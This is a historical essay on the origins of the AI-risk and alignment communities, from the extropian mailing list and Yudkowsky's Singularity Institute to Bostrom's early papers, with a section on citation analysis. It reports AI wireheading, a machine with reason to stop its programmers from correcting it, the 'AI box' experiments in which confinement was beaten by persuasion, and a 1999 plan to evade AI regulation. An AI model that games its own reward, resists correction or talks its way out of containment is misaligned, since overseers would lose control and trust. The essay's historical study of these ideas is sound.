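# How the AI-risk and AI-alignment communities formed, and whom they cited

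## What are the AI-risk and alignment communities, and how can their origins be traced?

The AI-risk community is a loose set of researchers, writers and donors who think that advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous harm, even cause human extinction, and try to reduce that danger. The AI-alignment community is the part of it that works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both grew mostly out of online discussion in the 1990s and 2000s and acquired institutes, money and an academic literature over the next two decades. By the late 2010s their questions had reached mainstream machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

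### The groups and their worries

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The most important transhumanist group for this history is the extropians, whose mailing list opened in 1991. Much of their discussion was hopeful, covering longer lives, cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival) and copying minds into computers, but there were also fears. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in a 1993 essay that greater-than-human intelligence would bring a "Singularity", after which people could no longer predict the future, and that human extinction was one possible result. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) discusses Vinge alongside the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity in 2045 and looked forward to it.

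The rationalist community gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members wrote about human error, covering cognitive biases, probability, and how to change one's mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and the most prolific early writer, thought this subject bore directly on AI. If the first superhuman machine went wrong, he reasoned, there might be no second attempt, so people would have to reason correctly in advance.

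Effective altruists ask where money or a career will do the most good. They encountered AI risk as one of several possible causes, competing with global poverty, and the case for it relied on the very large number of future people who would never live if humanity went extinct.

A small number of university scholars study existential risk in general. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom directed their best-known centre, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. These scholars treated AI as one risk among others, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

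Machine-learning safety researchers start from existing systems. They worry about a program that finds a loophole in its reward, or one that fails on inputs unlike its training data. Some came to this work because they feared human extinction, while others regard it as ordinary good engineering.

People often moved between these groups. Bostrom joined the extropian mailing list in 1995, helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, ran FHI from 2005, and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, which machine-learning researchers argued over. Anyone who counts him once in each group will mistake one person's involvement for several independent endorsements.

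### Terms, and a dispute over one of them

In an intelligence explosion, as the statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, machines able to design machines would design better ones, which would design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. Existential risk is Bostrom's term for a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's early name for a superhuman AI whose goals are reliably good for people. In the design that Burden et al. summarise, the machine's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would use experience to correct its concept of friendliness.

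AI safety is research meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Alignment is the part concerned with those systems' goals. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An AI perfectly aligned with a criminal would meet this definition but be no safer for anyone else.

Some writers also use the term "existential safety" for the extreme cases. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, held that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk. They argued that fixing those systems' safety problems might help later if the fixes carried over to stronger systems, but could do damage by creating false confidence if they didn't.

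The scope of "AI safety" is still disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest conception, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, including biased software and breaches of privacy. They contrast this with two narrower conceptions. The "catastrophic" conception, which they consider as old as the phrase "AI safety" itself, limits the field mainly to large-scale harm from future systems. The "engineering" conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

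Part of their case concerns what unifies the research. Interpretability, the attempt to find out how a model computes its answers, is equally useful for addressing bias and deception in models. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. Arguments that intelligent machines would tend to seek power are central to the field but involve no engineering methods.

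Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent will prevent more harm than one that rules out some projects in advance. This is nearly true by definition, and it assumes that people can rank projects well. Someone who thinks that extinction is far worse than any other harm, and that familiar harms tend to draw attention away from it, could accept the premise and still want a separate field.

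*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) takes a similarly broad view, based on a literature review that found a great deal of practical safety work on current systems. It warns that tying safety to extinction may exclude researchers who approach the subject differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) restricts "safety" to unintended harm and classes deliberate attacks under "security".

Where the history of these communities begins depends on how they are defined. Under the broad definition, their founders also include scholars of robot ethics and of discrimination by software. Under the definition focused on catastrophic risk, their origins go back to the extropians, Oxford and the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky helped start in 2000 and that was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

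### Links between papers

Much of the evidence about who influenced whom comes from reference lists, and researchers who study science have standard ways to turn these into maps. In an invented example with four papers, paper 1 dates from 1960 and paper 2 from 1980, and neither cites any of the others. Paper 3 (2005) and paper 4 (2010) both cite papers 1 and 2, but paper 4 does not cite paper 3.

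A direct citation is an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one, so the example has four arrows. *StatCite* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a large data set of statistics papers, represents citations as a grid of numbers A, where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if paper i cites paper j and 0 otherwise. In the example, A₃₁, A₃₂, A₄₁ and A₄₂ are 1 and every other entry is 0.

Co-citation links papers 1 and 2 because two later papers cite both. The strength of the link is the number of such papers, Σₖ Aₖ₁Aₖ₂ = 2.

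Bibliographic coupling joins papers 3 and 4, because they share references. Its strength is the number of references in common: Σₖ A₃ₖA₄ₖ = 2.

A co-authorship network links people who wrote a paper together, regardless of what the paper cites. If Lee and Novak wrote paper 3, and Novak and Ortiz wrote paper 4, the network links Lee to Novak and Novak to Ortiz. Lee and Ortiz are connected only through Novak and may never have met.

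Now suppose that ten papers from 2020 all cite papers 1 and 2. The co-citation strength of those two papers rises from 2 to 12, although their writers have done nothing new and may never have heard of each other. The coupling between papers 3 and 4 stays at 2, because their reference lists are already in print. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) points out this difference, which goes back to *Co‐citation in the scientific literature* (Small, 1973). Rising co-citation is a good sign that a field is forming a canon, the works it treats as its founding texts, but it doesn't reliably show who had read whom at the time.

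All such maps depend on which works they include. Deng and colleagues collected 189,101 articles from 62 journals and dropped every reference to a work outside that collection, which left only 157,277 of the articles with any citation links. The same rule would remove most of the early literature on AI risk, because it consisted of mailing-list posts, blog essays and papers that people put on their own websites.

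The starting list can also bias a citation map toward an existing account of the history. Garfield (1963), in *Citation indexes in sociological and historical research*, proposed that computers draw historical diagrams from citation data, and warned against using the numbers indiscriminately. For an early hand-drawn map of the history of DNA, which covered 40 milestone events and 65 papers, Garfield picked the papers with the help of a popular book by Isaac Asimov. A map made that way can rearrange the familiar history, but it is likely to miss people Asimov left out.

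### What a citation can record

Every reference counts the same in a citation network, but authors cite for different reasons. Sometimes they cite the source of an idea. Vinge's 1993 essay, for example, draws heavily on Good's account of the intelligence explosion, as Burden et al. note. Sometimes they cite a forerunner they found only after having the idea themselves. They may also cite earlier work to make the subject respectable, by showing that serious people have taken it seriously.

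The first kind is less common than one might hope. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) draws on a 2008 overview by Bornmann and Daniel of studies of why authors cite. In some of those studies, up to 50 percent of citations were routine and contributed nothing of substance to the citing paper, and up to 40 percent served mainly to persuade. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 9,380 authors on 17,154 of their own references. Respondents said that 54 percent of these references had little or no influence on them.

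These rates come from other fields, so there is no good reason to apply the 54 percent figure to AI risk. The survey also found that heavily cited papers receive more of the influential citations, because authors discover them earlier and read them more closely. A citation of a famous work can therefore reflect real influence, even when many other papers cite it too.

*Interpreting "altmetrics"* (2015) describes "persuasion with names", in which a writer cites established authorities to gain credibility by association. A community that began on mailing lists had an obvious reason to do this, but it is hard to prove in a particular case because a writer's motive for citing someone is rarely evident from the text.

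An early work can resemble later writing on AI risk without having influenced it. Borges (1951) observed that a group of older texts all resembled Kafka but did not all resemble one another, so nobody could have grouped them together until Kafka wrote. Similarly, in a dated list of early works on AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) files Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* under "perverse instantiation", a phrase from a then-unpublished book by Bostrom. In the story, robots under orders to keep people from harm end up interfering with every part of human life. The resemblance is real, but the entry is no evidence that Bostrom, or anyone else, took the idea from Williamson. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem called the habit of seeing earlier work as a forerunner of later ideas the "virus of the precursor", and *Georges Canguilhem and Historical Epistemology* (2024) connects the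 phrase with his objection to telling the history of science as the gradual unveiling of truth.

*Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (2019) takes up Henry Small's suggestion that some works become symbols for a concept, and that later authors may cite them to give credit, to win over a reviewer, or both. A citation of "Good 1965" may then mean little more than "intelligence explosion".

Dates are the best way to tell these uses apart. If an author stated an idea in 2001 and first cited its supposed source in 2008, the author probably read the source after forming the idea, unless a letter or mailing-list message shows earlier reading. Using a detail from outside the source's famous paragraph also suggests that the author read the source itself. A missing citation is weaker evidence, because writers stop crediting an idea once it is widely known.

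### The surviving sources

The archives of the extropian list and of SL4, a list that Yudkowsky launched around 2000, are the best source for establishing who said what first, because they preserve dated messages with their half-formed ideas and mistakes. However, they over-represent people who posted a lot and omit what people said in person. Very few records survive of conversations at MIT's AI laboratory before the web.

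Many early essays survive only as archived web pages. A saved copy proves that a page existed by a certain date, but not when its author wrote it or what earlier versions contained. Revision is a concern because Yudkowsky has said that most of what he wrote before 2002 is obsolete. Official filings sometimes provide the missing evidence. *Timeline of AI safety*, a detailed online chronology, uses the Singularity Institute's tax forms to show that until 2006 the institute's stated purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, which is not apparent from its later warnings.

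Reference lists carry firm dates, but they show the reading that an author chose to display. Informal writing often has none.

Participants have also written histories, which supply much of the connected narrative. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) includes one of the most influential, written while he was running the Singularity Institute. He was open about this, and apologised for giving his colleague Yudkowsky more room than Bostrom or the economist Robin Hanson. Later accounts rely on his. *History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves et al., summarises it for a community wiki, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence. *Timeline of AI safety* takes several of its forerunners from a 2013 blog post by Muehlhauser's institute. The Future of Humanity Institute also wrote its own history, *FHI Final Report*, which is useful for facts such as the initial three-year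 term but weaker as a judgement of the institute's importance. Critics have written histories too, and tend to stress transhumanism and the interests of wealthy funders.

A history's selection rules matter as much as its author's loyalties. *Timeline of AI safety* tries to include all important fiction and speculation before 2000, is more selective after that, and lists most of the AI-safety grants of one foundation, Open Philanthropy. The number of entries for a year therefore doesn't measure how much happened in it. Academic histories also contain errors. Burden et al. name Yudkowsky as the sole founder of the Singularity Institute, while the timeline also lists Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, and they date its change of name to 2012 instead of 2013. The date error is minor, but the omission matters because histories built from texts tend to leave out people who contributed something other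 than writing.

### Timeline, 1991 to 2018

Most of these dates follow *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991 | The extropian mailing list opens. |
| 1993 | Vinge publishes "The Coming Technological Singularity". |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute. |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky releases "Creating Friendly AI". |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford under Bostrom. |
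| 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias; Yudkowsky's posts there later seed LessWrong. |
| 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks* appears, with a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI. |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. |
| 2015 | AI researchers and risk scholars meet in Puerto Rico; OpenAI starts with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman. |
| 2016 | Dario Amodei and colleagues publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area. |
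| 2018 | The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opens. |

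## How did the extropian mailing list lead to the Singularity Institute?

In the late summer of 1988, Max More, a philosophy student, and his friend Tom Bell, who signed himself T. O. Morrow, produced 50 copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. It covered topics such as life extension, machine intelligence and space exploration. According to *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, its readers became a social network, which acquired an email list in 1991 and held its first conference in 1994. More and Bell also formed the Extropy Institute, which Vita-More (2006) dated to 1990 in a message to its members, *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*. More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, confirmed that Perry Metzger started the email list.

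Some subscribers already knew one another from two Californian projects whose members were used to planning for technology that did not exist yet. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had started the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare people for nanotechnology, by which they meant machines that build things atom by atom. Project Xanadu was Ted Nelson's attempt, begun long before the web, to link the world's documents into one system. Mark Miller, one of Xanadu's designers, wrote papers with Drexler. Robin Hanson, who worked on AI before becoming an economist, set up an internal betting market at Xanadu in 1990.

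Hanson was writing for *Extropy* by the early 1990s, before Bostrom joined the list in 1995. Yudkowsky was posting by November 1996, though his arrival is harder to date.

### What survives of the archive

The public record begins in the summer of 1996. On 25 July, More (1996) told subscribers in *The Extropian Principles* that the list had moved to a new server, run by David McFadzean, and that posts were now appearing in the archive.

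Subscribers' accounts of the earlier years don't quite agree. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom said that the list had once admitted only paying members and forbidden them to copy messages to anyone else. He said that "the early days were not archived", but also that the archives "are not published", which suggests that somebody had kept some record. Yudkowsky (1999) replied, largely in capitals, in *Re: Nextropians*. He compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria and told Newstrom, "That's part of humanity's HERITAGE you threw away there." He also said he had been under the impression that the list began in 1996, which would make sense if he first came across it around then.

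The publicly readable posts from 1996 and 1997 contradict the claim, repeated in later histories of AI risk, that subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private. The privacy rule most likely covered the members-only period and had lapsed by the time of the server move. Either way, the first five years are missing from the public record, including Bostrom's first months and most of Hanson's early contributions. Nobody can now check whether a particular subscriber was the first to raise the dangers of AI there in, say, 1993.

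The later years are well preserved. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* is a searchable copy that opened with about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors. There is a gap of roughly a year and a half between the old archive and the successor list's archive.

### Page 47

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a message to the list, Yudkowsky described how he came to believe in the Singularity. He had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's popular book about cryonics, space colonies and the people who believed in them, and hoped to live as an uploaded mind inside his favourite novels. Then, on page 47 of a library copy of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*, he read about a point in history "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then "I now know how I will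 be spending the rest of my life."

By his account, Yudkowsky published "Staring into the Singularity" a few months after reading Vinge, so he probably read Vinge in 1996, at 16 or 17. He recalled this only two years afterwards, which makes his account better evidence than most conversion stories. He did not mention Good, and any influence Good had on his thinking at this stage seems to have come through Vinge.

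Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay on 18 November 1996 in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, saying it would impress on readers how incomprehensible any being smarter than a human must be. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" A companion page was about making people more intelligent, so AI was not yet his only route to the Singularity.

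### The 1998 symposium

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he organised a written symposium on Vinge's concept, which he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The 34 invitees included Hanson himself, Bostrom, Drexler, Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, then 81. Thirteen people sent comments and Vinge answered them. An open discussion followed on the extropian list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

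In their comments, Bostrom and Yudkowsky took opposite sides on a question that became central to the field. Bostrom doubted that the world after the Singularity would be wholly unpredictable. He argued that a superintelligence would have whatever values its makers gave it, and would not adopt nobler ones just because it was clever. His example was a machine whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches. He did not think this was likely, because building such a machine by accident would take a serious mistake, and he could not imagine why anyone would build one on purpose.

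Yudkowsky, then 18, believed that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding out what is truly good. He therefore thought programmers should give it no arbitrary goals and should never try to control it except with truthful arguments. If he had to choose between humanity and the new minds, he would side with the new minds.

The discussion was sometimes testy. Hanson wanted Vinge to defend his own claims, and said he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, "If _I_ support his vision with a coherent analysis, that counts too." Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. Vinge gave a modest answer in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998). He thought superhuman intelligence plausible if technical progress continued for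 another few years, and he expected the resulting progress to be harder to understand than any in the past, which left open whether the outcome would be good.

The symposium also prompted Yudkowsky to move from advocacy to design. He thought a sceptical comment sent in by More underestimated how unlike a human an AI would be. On 7 September he posted *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), which announced a temporary version of a long technical essay that he estimated was about half finished. The essay was about what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can rewrite its own code, so that each improvement helps it make the next. He immediately drew on the essay in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a set of guesses about life after the Singularity.

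In his message about page 47, sent that same day, Yudkowsky wrote that he was still sure superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this "precludes taking us apart for spare atoms". He could accept that outcome, and he said his dedication to the Singularity was fairly unaffected as the probabilities varied between 0 and 90 percent. By 1998, he had already seen the possibility of extinction and did not consider it a reason to slow down.

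Late that year another subscriber, Billy Brown, answered Yudkowsky's argument that a seed AI should look for correct answers instead of the ones its programmers preferred. Brown agreed that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on a machine that rewrites itself, but he took this as a reason not to build one. He called the project "an *extremely* dangerous undertaking" and suggested building a non-sentient tool instead, which might enhance human beings soon enough to avoid an AI takeover. Yudkowsky had therefore heard the case for caution from another extropian well before he made it himself.

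### A plan to hurry

In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a smaller list for "Singularitarians". Its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky 1999), called the extropian list its "original parent" and listed the complaints about it: too little practical discussion, nobody with the resources to act, and too many poor posts. Members were to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". They were not to discuss philosophy, ethics or whether a future was "desirable in principle", which they could do on the extropian list. Because the movement had more brains than money, Yudkowsky was willing to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest.

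(The charter dates the launch to "Sunday, March 11th", and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed online chronology, repeats the March date. It is a slip. Yudkowsky sent the announcement on Monday 5 April and asked people to wait until the 11th, which was a Sunday.)

On 30 August another subscriber, Eugene Leitl, described the approach to the Singularity as a period of turmoil that people might not survive. Yudkowsky (1999) called this "untrue" in *Re: Singularity?*, arguing that with a worldwide computer network, some seed AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory connected to the internet, it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". Two days later, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked how the Extropy and Foresight institutes had got their founders, volunteers and first money, adding, "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know."

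Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted *The Plan to Singularity* in 1999 and published it on 1 January 2000. It focuses on the danger of nanotechnology, which he thought more likely than any other technology to wipe out the human race, and proposes AI as the remedy. He thought a seed AI had to reach superhuman intelligence before anyone fought a war with self-copying molecular machines, so he set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. Programmers around the world would develop the core of the AI in the open, as they had developed the Linux operating system. Companies would then build an industry on it, selling AI first as a tool for finding errors in software. Once the AI was intelligent enough, it would decide what to do next.

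The plan called for a non-profit, a "Singularity Institute", with one or two developers at first and perhaps a couple of dozen staff later. Yudkowsky expected most of the money to come eventually from Silicon Valley millionaires. He also expected opposition, and wanted supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI and to evade the rules if those attempts succeeded. He thought the project might have to move to Australia or China. The surviving copy dates from April 2001, so some of the wording may have been written after January 2000. But a note at the top marks much of the plan as obsolete since the institute's founding, and he would have had little reason to make a discarded plan look more reckless.

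### Shock levels and the founding of the institute

Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, was named after a scale he had devised for how much of the future a person can face calmly. At level 0, people are comfortable with the technology they already have. Level 1 covers advances such as virtual reality and living to a hundred, and level 2 covers medical immortality and travel between planets. Level 3 covers nanotechnology, uploading and AI equal to a human, and level 4 covers the Singularity and the end of life as we know it. According to *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a notice published by the Foresight Institute, people have picked their level correctly if the lower levels seem boring and the higher ones flaky.

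The scale was meant to help advocates persuade an audience without frightening it with ideas too far above its level. Readers soon began treating it more like a sign of status. In October 2000, Yudkowsky complained mildly in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that people used it for what fascinated them, when he had intended it to measure "what *didn't* shock you anymore".

The first SL4 message went out on 6 February 2000. Because the list was for people at level 4, members could skip the argument over whether superintelligence was possible, but they could still disagree about what to do. In April, Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article* recommended his own company's technology as a way to extend humanity's control of the universe while restraining growth enough to preserve "our essential humanity".

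Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was rewriting his design. On 18 May he announced a new version in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He signed as a member of the Extropy Institute and a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, and hoped to bring a printed copy of the paper to Foresight's meeting. Foresight ran his notice on its site as *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*.

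At that Foresight gathering, Yudkowsky talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about starting an organisation. The extropian list had already supplied the idea and the audience. The three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, with money from Atkins and Stoeckel, who later married.

The institute soon dropped much of the plan. Yudkowsky now thought that a private research team might build a seed AI without an industry's support, and he no longer planned to develop it openly. The goal stayed the same. On 2 September, while subscribers were joking about what to call Vinge's followers, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, "We don't care about the Singularity meme; we care about the Singularity itself."

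### The turn towards danger

The institute's early tax forms use the word "Friendly", but a charity files its return after the year it covers, so the word is better evidence of the institute's thinking in 2001 than in July 2000. By 18 April 2001 Yudkowsky was circulating a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work on how to give a machine good goals. His attention had therefore shifted to that problem within about fifteen months of a plan that left the machine to decide for itself.

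*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places the deeper change between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He later called this his "naturalistic awakening". Bostrom had made a similar argument in 1998. The wide range of dates is probably fair, since Yudkowsky later called most of his writing before 2002 obsolete, which suggests that he was still changing his mind after he had finished the book.

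By 2002 Yudkowsky was also trying to show that people could not simply lock a dangerous AI in. In his "AI box" experiments he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to release it, using only typed conversation. Nathan Russell let him out in March, and David McFadzean, the extropian list's administrator, did so in July. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge the arguments. Two releases by people from his own circle are weak evidence about gatekeepers in general, but they do count against the view that talk alone could never work.

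The institute still wanted to build superintelligence. In July 2001 it began work on Flare, a programming language for AI, which it cancelled in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote on the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book on rationality to attract them.

### "Creating Friendly AI"

Yudkowsky released version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001. It opens with praise from Goertzel and from Drexler, who wrote that the institute had begun to fill a blank spot "in the picture of humanity's future". Goertzel had posted to the extropian list and Drexler chaired Foresight, so their praise shows how people Yudkowsky already knew received the book. He cited very little of the existing work on the subject.

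The book starts from the claim that an AI would have no human instincts. It would not resent its makers or crave power for its own sake, the way robots do in films, because those drives evolved in people and nobody would have built them into the machine. For the same reason, it would not be kind unless it was designed to be.

Yudkowsky proposed that the machine pursue one top-level goal, Friendliness, and value everything else only as a means to it. A machine running a hospital, for example, would value electricity only as long as it expected electricity to help patients. He described two ways this could fail. In a "subgoal stomp", a means takes over and becomes an end in itself. In "wireheading", a term from experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains' pleasure centres, the machine alters its own measure of success instead of changing the world. His main defence was to have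 the machine judge any proposed change to itself by its present goals. A machine whose goal is healthy patients could predict that altering its measure of success would lead to fewer of them, so it would have a reason to leave the measure alone.

That defence works only if the present goals are right, and Yudkowsky assumed that the programmers would make mistakes. He proposed that the machine should treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, an approach he called external reference semantics. The programmers' statements would then be evidence about the goal rather than its definition.

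Suppose, for illustration, that the machine gives a probability of 0.6 to a literal reading of an instruction and 0.4 to a narrower one. The programmers then object to something it has done, and the objection is nine times as likely if they meant the narrower reading. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the probability of the narrower reading rises to (0.4 × 9) / (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1), or about 0.86. The machine changes course because it is designed to pursue the goal the programmers meant. If the literal reading had been its goal, the objection would not have changed that goal, and the machine would have had a reason to stop the programmers from interfering.

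Causal validity semantics extends this to the machine's own code. The machine should understand that fallible people wrote its goals, and that a typing error in them needs correcting.

This was an improvement on telling the machine only the truth and hoping that would be enough. But the scheme depends on the machine having correct beliefs about what human words and actions are evidence of. If those beliefs are wrong, more evidence may only make the machine more confident in the wrong goal. Yudkowsky also had no working system in which to test the scheme.

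### "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

The 2001 design also relied heavily on the programmers as examples of human morality, which raised the question of why their values should count for more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky addressed this question in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which he wrote around May 2004 under the title "Collective Volition". The institute announced it on its website that August.

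Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean, roughly, what a person would want with better information. If someone asks for box A because they believe it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving them box B satisfies their volition. He wanted the first superintelligence to make much larger corrections of this kind for all of humanity. It would extrapolate people's wishes by working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had spent longer growing up together. "Coherent" means that the machine acts only where these extrapolated wishes largely agree, and that it takes less agreement to stop the machine than to make it act.

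He saw reason for the machine to hold back if it could not predict what someone would want, or if the person's extrapolated wishes contradicted one another. The same applied if its conclusion was so far from the person's present views that he or she would not recognise it.

One argument for the proposal is that it leaves room for moral progress. Ancient Greeks who built their own morality into an all-powerful machine might have made slavery permanent. Another argument is that it gives rival groups less to fight over, since the procedure should in principle give the same result whoever runs it.

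In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to discover what is good by pure reasoning. In 2004 he still left most of the moral thinking to the machine, but he now thought it had to look for the answer in human minds, and that it would do so only if its builders designed it to.

It is much less clear whether there is an answer to find. People's extrapolated wishes might never converge, or might depend on the order in which their imagined selves learned things. The programmers would still have to choose how to extrapolate and whose wishes to include before the machine had any agreed human will to consult.

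## How did AI risk enter academic philosophy?

While Yudkowsky was working outside universities, a few philosophers within them came to AI risk through the broader question of how likely humanity is to go extinct.

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, had been writing about that question since the 1980s. Leslie (1996), in *The End of the World*, surveyed the possible causes, from nuclear war to accidents in particle physics, and asked why human extinction would be bad. In a newspaper summary written just before the book came out, he called computers a nearer threat than nanotechnology because they already helped to control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. He wrote that some AI researchers thought it might be good if computers replaced everyone. Leslie objected that such computers might not be conscious, in which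 case their lives would not be worth living. He added that the computers might soon be working towards this themselves, but he did not explain why they would want to.

### The doomsday argument

Leslie first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 percent. He raised this to 40 percent because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised in the early 1980s. According to Kopf, Krtous and Page (1994), Leslie expanded on Carter's largely unpublished lectures, and two physicists, Holger Nielsen and J. Richard Gott, independently found variants of the argument.

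Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* explains the idea with a hundred numbered cubicles. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, every cubicle gets one person, and if it lands tails, only cubicles 1 to 10 do. A woman who knows all this finds that she is in cubicle 7. Her chance of being there was 1 in 100 after heads and 1 in 10 after tails, so by Bayes' rule the probability of tails rises from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

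The argument then treats a person's place in the order of human births as a cubicle number. About 60 billion people were born before us. Suppose that humanity either dies out within a century, after 200 billion births in all, or colonises the galaxy and reaches 200 trillion. A birth rank of 60 billion is a thousand times more likely in the first case. Someone who initially assigned a 5 percent probability to early extinction would have to raise it to (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95), or about 98 percent.

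Most people feel that this must be wrong, but they disagree about why. The main question is whether we may reason as if each of us were a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. The physicist Dennis Dieks replied that a person is also more likely to exist if the species will be very numerous, and that this exactly cancels the shift. The shift also disappears if there are many alien civilisations and the draw includes their members. Philosophers are still working on the subject. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* rejects the Carter–Leslie argument but defends a related one.

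The doomsday argument mattered to the history of AI risk, even if it fails, because it turned human extinction into a technical problem about probability, and philosophy journals were willing to publish work on that. Bostrom wrote his doctoral dissertation on the argument at the London School of Economics, and articles on it followed in *Mind* and *Synthese*. His early papers on AI appeared in much less prominent places.

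### Bostrom's first papers on AI

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) proposed that philosophers try to predict the future. He thought that technological change raised questions too broad for any one kind of specialist, and that a philosopher who learned enough science could help answer them. His examples were the doomsday argument, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien life, and a "philosophy of superintelligence" that nobody had yet founded. He thought superintelligence was more likely than not within 40 years. The essay circulated on his website and appeared in print in 2000 in *Coloquia Manilana*, a Philippine journal.

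The part on superintelligence mostly lists questions, including whether people could program such a mind to be good and whether it could outwit precautions against it. Bostrom worked through one about motivation. He imagined a machine that fully understands itself and can rewrite itself, and whose makers reward it with pleasure for solving a physics problem. If its ultimate goal is pleasure, it will switch the pleasure on directly and ignore the physics. A machine whose ultimate goal is the solution has no reason to do this, because feeling pleased would not solve the problem.

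This is the same failure that Yudkowsky called wireheading in 2001, and the remedy is much the same. Bostrom last revised the web version in September 1998, so he had the argument at least two and a half years earlier. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky got it from him, since both were on the extropian list and the idea was easy to reach independently.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, tried to estimate when superintelligence might arrive. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills, whatever it was made of. The paper appeared in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, and that August he posted almost the same definition to the extropian list in an FAQ entry.

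He based his estimate of the computing power required on the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 connections each. Each connection carries some 100 signals a second, and he allowed 5 bits for each signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure, 10¹⁴, by estimating the computing needed to do the work of the retina and scaling up. The fastest computer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would pass 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

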